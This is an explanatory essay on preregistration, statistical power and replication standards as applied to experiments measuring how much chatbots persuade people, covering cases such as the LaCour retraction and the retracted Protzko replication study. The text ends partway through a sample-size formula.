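# Preregistration, statistical power and replication standards in AI persuasion studies

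## What went wrong in psychology and the remedies it adopted

AI persuasion studies are experiments that measure how much a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, changes what people think. The topics range from tax policy to conspiracy theories, and the results inform election policy, safety testing of new models and public debate. The methods come mostly from social psychology and political science. In the 2010s, psychologists discovered that many of their field's published findings did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiments. In response, they adopted rules that required researchers to write down their analysis before seeing the data, recruit enough participants, account for the number of tests they ran, and share their data. The same rules are a reasonable standard for judging experiments with chatbots.

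### What a persuasion experiment measures

In a typical experiment, participants read a statement, such as "The government should raise the minimum wage", and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. People in the treatment group talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement. People in the control group talk with the model about something unrelated, or do nothing. Everyone then rates the statement again.

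The effect is the difference in average agreement between the treatment and control groups, in percentage points (pp) on the 0 to 100 scale. If average agreement ends at 58 in the treatment group and 51 in the control group, the effect is 7 pp. Researchers compare the two groups, rather than measure the change within the treatment group, because ratings drift a little when people answer the same question twice, whatever happens in between. Subtracting the control group's average removes this drift. Some researchers also calculate a standardised effect by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how widely people's answers spread. With a standard deviation of 25, 7 pp is 0.28 standard deviations.

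Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. In any one experiment, though, one group will have somewhat more agreeable people by chance, so researchers need a way to judge whether a difference of 7 percentage points is due to more than chance.

Researchers usually test for an effect with a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant". This is often misread as a 95 per cent chance that the effect is real, but that chance also depends on how plausible the effect was to begin with. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the interval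 around a difference of 7 percentage points runs from about 2 to 12, and the p-value is about 0.005.

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect when a true effect of a given size exists. Suppose the model's true effect is 3 pp. An experiment with the same 400 people has a power of about 22 per cent, so it will miss the effect nearly four times in five. And there is a nastier problem. With that many people, a difference has to reach about 4.9 pp before it counts as significant. So whenever the experiment does "work", the estimate is at least 1.6 times the truth. If journals then publish the significant results and researchers keep the others in a drawer, the literature fills up with effects that are too big, without anyone having done anything dishonest. (How many people an experiment needs is a calculation of its own, and a later section works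 through one.)

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. A single test of an effect that does not exist has a 5 per cent chance of coming out significant. With twenty independent tests of such effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A study that tests two models on ten political issues already runs twenty tests. Statisticians have corrections for this, which a later section applies to a real case, but every correction requires a count of the tests, and psychologists had not been keeping one.

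### How flexible analysis produces false positives

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) set out to produce evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, the study found that those who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The researchers used real participants and legitimate statistics, and every statement in their report was true.

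"False-Positive Psychology" made its point through the details it first left out of its report. The researchers had tested 34 students, not the 20 they reported, because they had also used a third song, by a children's group, which they dropped. They had asked ten further questions, including the square root of 100 and how much the students would enjoy eating at a diner. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

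Simmons and colleagues used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for such decisions in collecting and analysing data, which can change a result. To measure how much these decisions raise the false-positive rate, they simulated experiments in which no effect existed, using 15,000 samples at a time with 20 observations in each group. A test with a single fixed analysis gives 5 per cent false positives. The table shows the rates when the simulated researcher could choose whichever analysis came out significant.

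| What the researcher may choose | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

None of these practices looks like cheating. Every study requires such decisions, and at the time most researchers made them after seeing the data. Checking the results repeatedly produces more false positives than researchers might expect. If there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each person per group and gives up at 50 will still find a significant result 22 per cent of the time. Simmons and colleagues cited a survey in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim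 results to decide when to stop collecting data.

These simulations show that a significant p-value carries very little information without an account of the choices behind it. They cannot establish how many published findings are false, though people have often read them that way. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) reports that many later articles quoted the 2011 paper to suggest a high rate of false positives in psychology.

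The 2011 paper proposed disclosure as the remedy. Authors should fix the stopping rule in advance and report it, list every measure and condition, and give the results with and without exclusions and statistical adjustments. They should also collect at least 20 observations per group. That minimum now looks too low, because an experiment of that size is far too small to detect the effects that most persuasion researchers study. Some people also took the rule as an argument against large samples. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) open their look back at the paper with a passage from a 2012 article in a leading journal that cited them to defend a small sample, on the grounds that an unnecessarily large one could have led to a false positive. This was wrong, because with a fixed analysis the false-positive rate is 5 per cent at any sample size, and a larger sample only adds power.

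### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that running only one analysis does not protect a researcher from false positives. They regretted the term "p-hacking", and their own earlier talk of "fishing expeditions", because both suggest a person who tries test after test until one comes out right. They thought that few researchers do this, and that researchers instead run one sensible analysis which they would not have run had the data looked different.

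They illustrate this with a made-up study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths test when its questions are about health care or about the military. The theory predicts that context matters. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological. A pattern found only among women would also fit, since women may be more sensitive to context. So would a difference between men and women when neither group shows the pattern alone. The researcher must also choose who counts as a Democrat on a seven-point scale and what to do with independents. For any one dataset the right analysis can seem obvious, and the researcher performs just one test. But a p-value depends on what would happen across all the datasets that chance might have produced, and across those datasets the researcher would have run many different analyses, a good number of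 which would have given p < 0.05.

Gelman and Loken write a test as a function T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, coding, adjustments and comparisons. If φ is fixed beforehand, the p-value has its textbook meaning. If the choices depend on the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)), and the textbook p-value is wrong even though the researcher computed it only once.

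Gelman and Loken also gave real examples, including two papers on how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour, published by different teams in the same journal in the same year. One team compared days 6 to 14 with all other days and reported an effect for women in general. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, excluded the remaining days, and reported opposite effects for single and married women. Both teams could cite earlier literature for their choice of days, but neither had preregistered it. The second team reported a swing of around 20 percentage points in how women intended to vote, which Gelman and Loken found implausible because polling shows that very few people change their vote intention during a presidential campaign. Readers can apply the same check to studies that report surprisingly large effects of chatbots on voters.

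Researchers studying AI persuasion face familiar choices about analysis. They must decide whether to include people who quit the conversation halfway or typed one-word answers, and whether the outcome is the rating of a single statement or the average of four. If the model shifted the views of moderates but not partisans, they must decide whether to treat that as the finding. Different answers to these questions are defensible, so researchers who decide after seeing the data can choose the answers that produce the result they want and still justify them.

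### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration directly addresses the problem of forking paths. It is a dated public record of the hypotheses, design and analysis plan, made before the researchers see the data. A useful preregistration specifies the sample size or stopping rule, the main outcome, the exclusions and the statistical model, preferably as code. A vague one ("we expect the chatbot to be persuasive") is of little use because it leaves most analytic choices open. Some journals also accept articles based on their plans before the data exist. These articles are called registered reports and are covered in their own section.

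A recorded plan lets readers distinguish confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. Researchers fix a confirmatory analysis before seeing the data, so readers can take its p-value more or less at face value. They choose an exploratory analysis after seeing the data, so its p-value is only a hint to follow up. Exploration is legitimate and produces most interesting ideas, but it is wrong to present an exploratory result as if it had been planned.

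Gelman and Loken were lukewarm about preregistration for their own research. They work largely with public data on elections and opinion that they already know well, and wrote that their most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time". That objection is fair for research on wars or financial crises, but much weaker for online persuasion experiments, where researchers with enough money can recruit another thousand participants in a few days. Where new data are that easy to collect, Gelman and Loken recommended following an exploratory experiment with a preregistered replication. Their model was a team led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, which had found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, the team repeated the study under a fixed plan, with a large new sample and an estimated power of over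 99 per cent, and the effect disappeared (p = 0.59).

### One hundred replications

To learn how common the problem was beyond that one finding, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. It reported the results in 2015 in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. By default, each team repeated the last experiment in an article, to prevent anyone from picking an easy target. The teams asked the original authors for materials and comments, registered their protocols publicly and archived their data, and a second analyst recomputed every result.

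Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a significant effect, but only 35 of those 97 effects were significant again in the same direction. The replications had an average calculated power of about 92 per cent, so about 89 should have succeeded if the original effects had all been real and accurately estimated. The average effect, expressed as a correlation (a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1), fell by about half, from 0.403 to 0.197. In social psychology, the parent field of persuasion research, 14 of 55 effects replicated, compared with 21 of 42 in cognitive psychology.

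The other 62 findings were not necessarily false. The teams had calculated their power from the original effect sizes, and if those were inflated, as the halving suggests, the replications had less power to detect the true effects than the 92 per cent implies. Some of the failures will be false negatives. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) also argued, in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, that flexible design and analysis can produce a failed replication as easily as a successful one. That is a reason to preregister replications too, as the Open Science Collaboration did. The halving of the average effect is harder to explain away than the count of successes, because it does not depend on which side of 0.05 each result fell. It is also what one would expect from low power combined with a preference for significant results.

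The collaboration also found that original results with p-values close to 0.05 replicated less often, as did results that raters found surprising. The experience and expertise of the original team made almost no difference. A surprising effect with a p-value of 0.04 in a new persuasion study therefore deserves suspicion, even when it comes from an experienced team.

### The canvassing study that never held up

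The collaboration used the word "reproducibility" in its paper's title, but it measured what is now more often called replication. Suppose researchers publish an experiment in which a short doorstep conversation makes voters warmer towards a minority. The result is reproducible if another person can run the published code on the published data and get the same number. It replicates if repeating the experiment with the same script and new voters gives a consistent result. It generalises if it also holds in other towns, for other minorities, or with a chatbot in place of the canvasser. In a famous case in persuasion research, the results were fully reproducible from the published data, but nobody could show that the survey behind them had ever taken place.

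In December 2014 *Science* published an experiment by the political scientists Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at UCLA, and Donald Green of Columbia University. They reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser greatly improved voters' feelings towards gay people, and that the improvement lasted for months. The finding was striking because most effects in the field are small and fade quickly, and newspapers and radio programmes covered it widely.

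David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, which they wrote with the political scientist Peter Aronow (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), recounts that they launched a pilot on 6 May 2015 and got a far lower response rate than the original, in which over 12 per cent of invited voters had supposedly joined the survey. On 15 May they rang the survey firm they believed had done the work to ask how it had got so many people to respond. The firm had never heard of the project and had never employed anyone by the name they gave.

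Broockman and colleagues went back to the data that LaCour had posted online. The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 to 100. The study's voters supposedly came from two separate non-random samples in Los Angeles County, yet the distribution of their first ratings was statistically indistinguishable from that of a 2012 national survey that LaCour had access to. People answer thermometers erratically, but first and second ratings correlated at 0.97 in the control group of the second study. Real respondents also like round numbers, but the number of people in that control group who answered exactly 50 fell from 231 of 1,203 in the first wave to 34 of 1,039 in the second. Broockman and colleagues then took the national survey, added random noise to each answer and cut off anything below 0 or above 100. The result was indistinguishable from the study's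 third wave.

They also ran the published analysis on the posted file to make sure it was the right one, and got exactly the published estimate of 6.8 points. The result was fully reproducible, but this case shows that reproducibility guarantees little by itself, and that the important thing was that the file was public.

Green read the report and agreed that a retraction was in order unless LaCour could answer it. On 19 May he asked *Science* to retract the paper, which it did on 28 May. *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015) gave as reasons that participants had not been paid and that the funding statement was false, and added that LaCour had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. In a 23-page reply, summarised in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*, he disputed his critics' methods and timeline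 and said that the data had been destroyed because of confidentiality requirements. According to *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015), he admitted that the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist.

Preregistration apparently would not have prevented this. UNC's reading list on the affair, *High profile study on attitude change concerning gay marriage*, includes an advance registration of the study with EGAP, a network that keeps a registry of political experiments. A registered plan stops honest people from fooling themselves, but it doesn't stop anyone from inventing data. Simmons and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that their disclosure rules would not help against wilful deception. The defences against it are open data and other people with a reason to examine them.

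### The experiment that did take place

Broockman and Kalla told Retraction Watch, in *Science advances incrementally* (2016), that the retraction "simply meant the hypothesis was unproven". They had been preparing their own experiment in Miami on attitudes towards transgender people, and they carried on with it.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) invited 68,378 registered voters by post to an online survey that had no visible link to any campaign. Only 1,825 answered, or 2.7 per cent, which makes the earlier 12 per cent look implausible. The researchers then randomly assigned households to one of two visits. In the treatment group, canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about a time when others had judged them for being different, and about how that might resemble the experience of transgender people. In the placebo group, canvassers talked about recycling. People who open the door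 to strangers differ from people who don't, so the placebo visits let the researchers compare only people who had opened the door. These 501 people received further surveys over the next three months.

The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on the thermometer, and on a broader index of acceptance the difference lasted at least three months. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and drafted the analysis code in advance. They published the data and code, and Gabriel Lenz, a Berkeley professor, independently verified that the data collection had taken place.

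Broockman and Kalla's evidence that canvassing increased acceptance of transgender people is solid, but their evidence that it increased support for a law protecting them from discrimination is more tentative. The two groups did not differ on the law after three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had explained to the treatment group. Before collecting the six-week answers, they registered this suspicion and a plan to add a definition to the question from that survey onwards. They then found a difference of 0.36 on a scale from −3 to +3, with p below 0.05. That test is confirmatory because the change was registered in advance, but the change was prompted by two surveys that had found no difference, and readers can take that into account only because the record is public. Two further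 results on the law, one straight after voters had watched an attack advertisement and one at three months, are significant on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Both would narrowly miss significance at the 0.05 level on the usual two-tailed test.

It was also only one study, as Broockman and Kalla themselves said. Four years later they published three more preregistered field experiments in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven US locations. Some conversations were again about transgender people and others were about unauthorised immigrants, so the experiments tested both whether the earlier result replicated and whether it generalised to another group. Broockman and Kalla again found lasting reductions in prejudice.

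## Registered reports and the retracted study of whether reform works

Broockman and Kalla publicly recorded their change of plan, but ordinary preregistration does not force researchers to do so. They can register a plan and depart from it without saying so. They can also follow the plan, find no effect and never write the study up, or write it up and have several journals reject it as dull. Registered reports address these problems by having the journal review the plan and accept the article in principle before the researchers collect any data.

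### From plan to publication

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot can change people's views on the minimum wage. It first writes the introduction and methods of its article, including the hypothesis, sample size, exclusions and statistical model. The journal's editors reject unsuitable submissions and send the rest to reviewers for stage 1 review. A reviewer might say that 200 people are too few, or that the control group should also talk with a chatbot. The team can still make these changes because it has not yet run the study. The journal then rejects the plan or accepts the article in principle.

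TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* require authors to follow the reviewed procedures exactly when they run the experiment. Authors must then submit the finished manuscript for stage 2, with the raw data, study materials and laboratory log in a public repository. The reviewers check whether the manuscript matches the plan and whether the authors interpret the findings sensibly, but they cannot reject it for finding that the chatbot changed nobody's mind.

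The promise to publish removes authors' and journals' preference for positive results, a bias that preregistration leaves untouched. Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, noted that researchers otherwise have few incentives to run replications or report negative findings. The two rounds of review also require reviewers to read the plan, which often nobody does with an ordinary preregistration. They check first whether the plan is specific enough and later whether the team followed it.

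A journal that promises to publish any result may have to publish an uninformative one. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, an estimated effect of 2 pp has a confidence interval from about −3 to 7, which is compatible with no effect and with quite a large one. The *Journal of Consumer Research*'s *JCR Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) suggest that authors define in advance the conditions under which their test would be informative, or choose a design that is likely to be informative whatever happens, for example because it will estimate an important effect precisely. In a chatbot experiment, one condition might be that most participants finish the conversation, because a null result means little if they quit after one line.

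Registered reports still depend on honesty, since a team could run its experiment before submitting the plan for it. Reviewers can also approve a poor measure of persuasion.

### Fewer positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary articles. The ordinary articles reported a positive result for 96 per cent of these hypotheses, and the registered reports for 44 per cent.

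The 96 per cent is far higher than a rough calculation would predict. If half of all tested hypotheses are true, and studies have 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false positive rate, then 42.5 per cent of tests will be positive: 40 per cent correctly and 2.5 per cent falsely. To reach 96 per cent honestly, psychologists would need to be right about nearly every hypothesis and have about 96 per cent power. The ordinary literature much more likely omits many negative results, contains many false positives, or both.

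It is harder to say how much of the gap the format itself produced, because authors weren't randomly assigned to registered reports and may choose them for risky hypotheses or for replications of findings they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues called reduced publication bias and less inflation of false-positive rates a plausible factor.

Ordinary preregistration may achieve part of the same thing. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64 per cent of preregistered psychology publications, including registered reports, and in 79 per cent of the others. The median effect size was 0.16 in the preregistered group and 0.36 in the rest. Within the preregistered group, average effects were similar for registered reports (0.18) and ordinary preregistered studies (0.22). Again, the researchers who ran the studies had chosen whether to preregister them.

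Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The reviewers rated the registered reports clearly higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis and about the same for novelty. The novelty ratings count against the worry that the format produces only dull research. But reviewers can often recognise a registered report, and several members of the team, including Nosek, were advocates of the format. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) set out to match registered reports with similar standard articles, and she still wrote that there was relatively little evidence that the format works.

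### The study of whether reform works

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues, which seemed to provide the missing evidence for the reforms as a whole. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs a widely used registry for research plans, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote "False-Positive Psychology".

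Four laboratories spent six years on the project. Each explored freely until it believed it had found a new effect. It then had to set that early evidence aside and test the effect again with a preregistered plan and a large sample. All four laboratories then repeated the test. They did this for 16 effects. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86 per cent of the replications succeeded, and credited "rigour-enhancing practices": confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* reported that the effects in the independent replications were on average 97 per cent as large as in the first laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50 per cent in earlier replication projects.

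Those two percentages measure different things. Earlier projects compared replications with published results, which selection for significance tends to inflate. Protzko and colleagues compared replications with confirmatory tests that were included regardless of their results. There is no reason to expect an unselected estimate to shrink in replication, even if the true effect is tiny. Any shrinkage would have occurred between the exploratory pilots and the confirmatory tests, and the article includes little information about the pilots.

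Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised the more basic objection that the project had no comparison group, as Gelman (2023) reported in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research*. All four laboratories used all the practices, so the data could not show what effect the practices had. They also found the definition of success unusual. A replication counted as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not its result was consistent with the confirmatory test, and the total included laboratories' replications of their own findings.

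Protzko and colleagues stated that they had preregistered all their analyses, including those for the project as a whole, which seemed to rule out a definition chosen to fit the data. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes checking the project's public files and finding two analysis plans. The first, from 2018, set out an analysis that ended up in the article's appendix. The second, from 2019, listed exploratory analyses that did not appear in the article. Neither plan seemed to cover the main result, and the team had added the files with that result about a year after the second plan.

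The 2018 plan had "Decline Effect" in its title because the project began, according to the Fetzer Franklin Fund's *Deciphering the Decline Effect*, as a study of why many scientific findings seem to get smaller over time. Jonathan Schooler, who led one of the laboratories, wanted to test whether observing an effect makes it fade. The published article turned the study of this rather strange hypothesis into a test of research reform. Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), objected that replicability had not been the project's original outcome.

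The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the article in September 2024. In the retraction notice, which Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the editors objected that the authors had misstated which hypotheses they designed the project to test, and had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. The editors also said that the authors had selected outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data" and had reported their data and analyses incompletely. Hullman, whom the journal had asked to be a reviewer, added that the article claimed preregistrations for the pilots, but she could find only a handful. Before publication, two reviewers had complained about the missing detail on the pilots.

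Nosek gave his account in Clearer Thinking's *Highs and lows on the road out of the replication crisis* (2024). He said the team had preregistered every individual experiment and had claimed only that in the first manuscript. The false statement about the whole project appeared in the next revision. He could not say who had added it, and called his own failure to notice it "the most fundamentally embarrassing part". The team had always meant to report significance rates and effect sizes, but had not foreseen how many ways there were to calculate them, and chose which to use while writing. He thought they should have reported every version. Nosek remained more confident than his critics that good practices had produced high replicability, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree.

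The critics did not accept that it was an innocent mistake. In a comment under Hullman's post, one of them wrote that the authors had obscured the purpose of the study and held back unfavourable results or moved them to the supplement. The authors treated the editors' letter as an invitation to revise and resubmit, but the critic said that the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper, presumably on the decline effect. In November 2024 Nosek said that some of the teams were examining what had happened in the pilots. In another comment on the post, Gelman did not object to the retraction but thought that journals would have to retract "zillions of papers every month" if they applied this standard to everyone.

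This case shows that "preregistered" describes a particular analysis rather than a whole article, though it does not show that the reforms fail. Protzko and colleagues had registered their experiments, but their headline claim rested on an analysis they had not registered. A reader of an AI persuasion study should therefore open the registration, check that it predates data collection, find the result that supports the title, and see whether the plan contains that test with the same outcome and exclusions. This takes perhaps twenty minutes. Reviewers at a leading journal apparently did not do it for the Protzko article, whose authors included some of the best-known reformers in psychology.

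### Replication rates in 2026

Better evidence on how often findings replicate came in April 2026 from Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme involving 865 researchers and funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other SCORE teams reran the original analyses or asked independent analysts to try their own. The table uses figures from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

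| Check | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Repeated the original analysis for 143 papers | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Had at least five analysts analyse the same data for each of 100 papers | 34% of reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect; 74% reached the same conclusion |
| Replication | Tested the claims of 164 papers on new or independent data | 49% were significant with the original pattern |

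Low power does not explain the failed replications. The median replication had 99.6 per cent power to detect the original effect. Even if the true effects were three quarters of the published size, the replications that collected new data would have had a median power of 94.5 per cent. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. When each paper counts once, nearly 10 per cent of replications found a significant effect with a pattern opposite to the original.

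The 49 per cent depends on how one defines success, a problem that Protzko and colleagues also ran into. Tyner and colleagues reported the rates under all 13 definitions they applied, which ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which favours the original because its positive result counts towards the total.

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often reply that the replicators did a poor job. An earlier project, Many Labs 5, tested this objection by repeating replications from the 2015 project with protocols that experts had reviewed and revised in advance. According to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well*, the median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original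 studies.

The robustness figures quantify the effect of Gelman and Loken's forking paths. Independent analysts worked from the same data as the published article and chose the analysis they thought best, and only about a third of them got nearly the same effect size. Reproducibility depended heavily on what authors had shared. When both data and code were available, 77 per cent of results matched precisely, compared with 11 per cent when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

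The SCORE papers date from 2009 to 2018, mostly from before preregistration and data sharing became common, and their median original sample was about 200. Their results therefore don't show that half of all AI persuasion findings are false. Preregistered experiments with thousands of participants should replicate more often, but SCORE did not test that, and after the retraction there is little direct evidence for it.

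### The case against preregistration

Some critics think the reformers are fixing the wrong problem. Szollosi, Navarro and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If that link is weak, a clean p-value does not help, and they saw little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories. If a preregistered experiment found that a chatbot raised agreement by 3 percentage points, researchers still would not know whether the facts, the fluent prose or the wish to please a polite conversation partner caused the increase, so they could say little about the next chatbot.

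This is a good argument against treating preregistration as sufficient, but a weaker one against using it. An election regulator may need to know whether a particular chatbot moves voters by 0 or 3 points, even if nobody can explain why. A theory of the effect is also only useful if the estimate it explains is trustworthy.

Gelman objects to the order of priorities. His list starts with describing clearly what the researchers did, followed by using a stronger treatment, studying the people and situations where effects are likely to be largest, and measuring outcomes and starting points better. He thinks preregistration makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves with noise but cannot fix a study that measures a small, variable effect badly. A researcher commented under his post that a stronger treatment can change the question, and Gelman agreed that there is a trade-off. The trade-off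 applies to persuasion research because an hour of conversation with a chatbot may persuade people more than a single message does, but studying it reveals little about the effect of single messages.

Devezer and colleagues criticised the statistical reasoning behind the reforms. They argued that reformers had spread rules without formal proof, including that researchers must never use the same data twice and that exploratory work is poor practice. *The torture of straw men*, whose author had advocated similar ideas, replied that these were exaggerated versions of what reformers had claimed. Devezer and colleagues have a point about the first rule. Researchers can check their data several times and keep the false-positive rate at 5 per cent if they use a stricter threshold at each look. But the right threshold depends on how many looks they intended, and a dated plan is the simplest way for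 anyone else to know that.

A more practical complaint is that researchers ignore their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their registrations. Only two had no deviations. One study disclosed all of its deviations, and nine disclosed none. In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration does not help readers judge the severity of a test once researchers may change the plan. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Rubin's claim seems too strong when researchers disclose the change, because readers can then ask what prompted it and what the original analysis would have shown. When researchers hide the change, readers who don't open the registration trust the result more than they should, which leaves them worse off than if there had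 been no plan.

Hullman reached a similar view after the retraction. She had assumed that open-science practices did some good and little harm, but came to worry that they offered false assurance. Klonsky (2024) argued that requiring preregistration would damage psychology, a claim disputed in a reply listed in FORRT's *Methodological Reform*. The researcher who had challenged Gelman gave a more modest defence of preregistration. After several years of preregistering, his laboratory had mostly learned that it had not thought properly about what to do with the data, and he still considered a plan better than none.

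### Keeping up with new models

Registered reports address several of these complaints, because reviewers can reject a vague plan and catch a hidden deviation. Yet the best-known AI persuasion experiments have used ordinary preregistration. One likely reason is that Stage 1 review can take months, during which the company may replace or withdraw the model that the study was designed to test.

How much the delay matters depends on the question. A developer who must decide next week whether a new model is safe to release cannot wait for a journal. But if the question is whether personalisation makes arguments more persuasive, the plan can give a rule for choosing the model when data collection begins. The wait may then do less harm than it seems, because much of it comes before the experiment and the team can still test a current model. Ordinary articles also go through months of review, but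 after the experiment, so their results age during review.

Some journals and platforms offer quicker or more flexible versions of registered reports. Peer Community In Registered Reports, a free reviewing service, lets authors book reviewers with a short outline while they are still writing the full plan. Editage, a company that sells services to authors, describes two other variants. In an incremental registered report, researchers add a new study to a plan that a journal has already accepted. In a programmatic one, they publish several articles from a single approved plan. The programmatic version looks well suited to AI persuasion, because a team could repeat one approved design with each new generation of models, which would also make the results comparable over time. The Center for Open Science has gone further with its Lifecycle Journal, a pilot that Nosek described in 2024. Reviewers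 and other evaluators assess each project publicly from the plan to the final report, and authors can correct the article when someone finds an error.

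## Choosing a sample size: an experiment on warnings about chatbot bias

Reviewers of a registered report can send a plan back because its sample is too small. To judge this, they need to know how many people would be enough, which depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. One recent experiment on warnings about chatbot bias is a useful example because the researchers published the numbers behind their sample size and were frank about the weakest of them.

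### The experiment

American politicians increasingly accuse chatbots of political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether such accusations make a chatbot less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. They asked participants how much they agreed with six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. About 93 per cent agreed at least moderately with one or more of the claims. Each of them then discussed one claim they agreed with for three rounds with ChatGPT (the model GPT-4.1), which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

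Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four arms:

- The control group saw a waiting screen with no information.
- The "undirected" group read that chatbots can have biases, which their makers try to reduce.
- The "light" group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones.
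- The "heavy" group read a similar warning, plus facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A real photograph showed him with a politician from that party.

The outcome was agreement with the mistaken claim on a scale from 0 to 4, and anyone who switched to the economists' statement scored 0. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 in the light-warning group and 0.86 in the heavy-warning group. The heavy warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40), and the light one by 23 per cent (9 to 35). The undirected warning made almost no difference. In the control group, 34.4 per cent of people abandoned the claim completely, compared with 22.1 per cent in the heavy-warning group.

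The preregistered hypothesis compared the heavy warning with the control group, so this result is confirmatory. DiGiuseppe and Robison departed from their plan in one respect, which they reported in a footnote. They had intended to adjust for extra background variables chosen by an algorithm, but left them out because the adjustment barely improved precision.

### From an effect to a number of people

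The researchers wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a warning if it cut persuasion by a quarter. This reduction was their minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect a study would detect with a stated power. In a pilot study, the chatbot had lowered agreement by 0.91 points, with a standard deviation of 1.43. A quarter of 0.91 is 0.23 points, and dividing by 1.43 gives a standardised effect of 0.16, which they rounded down to d = 0.15.

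The number of people needed in each arm is then approximately

n = 2(1 − R²)(z_α + z_power)² / d²

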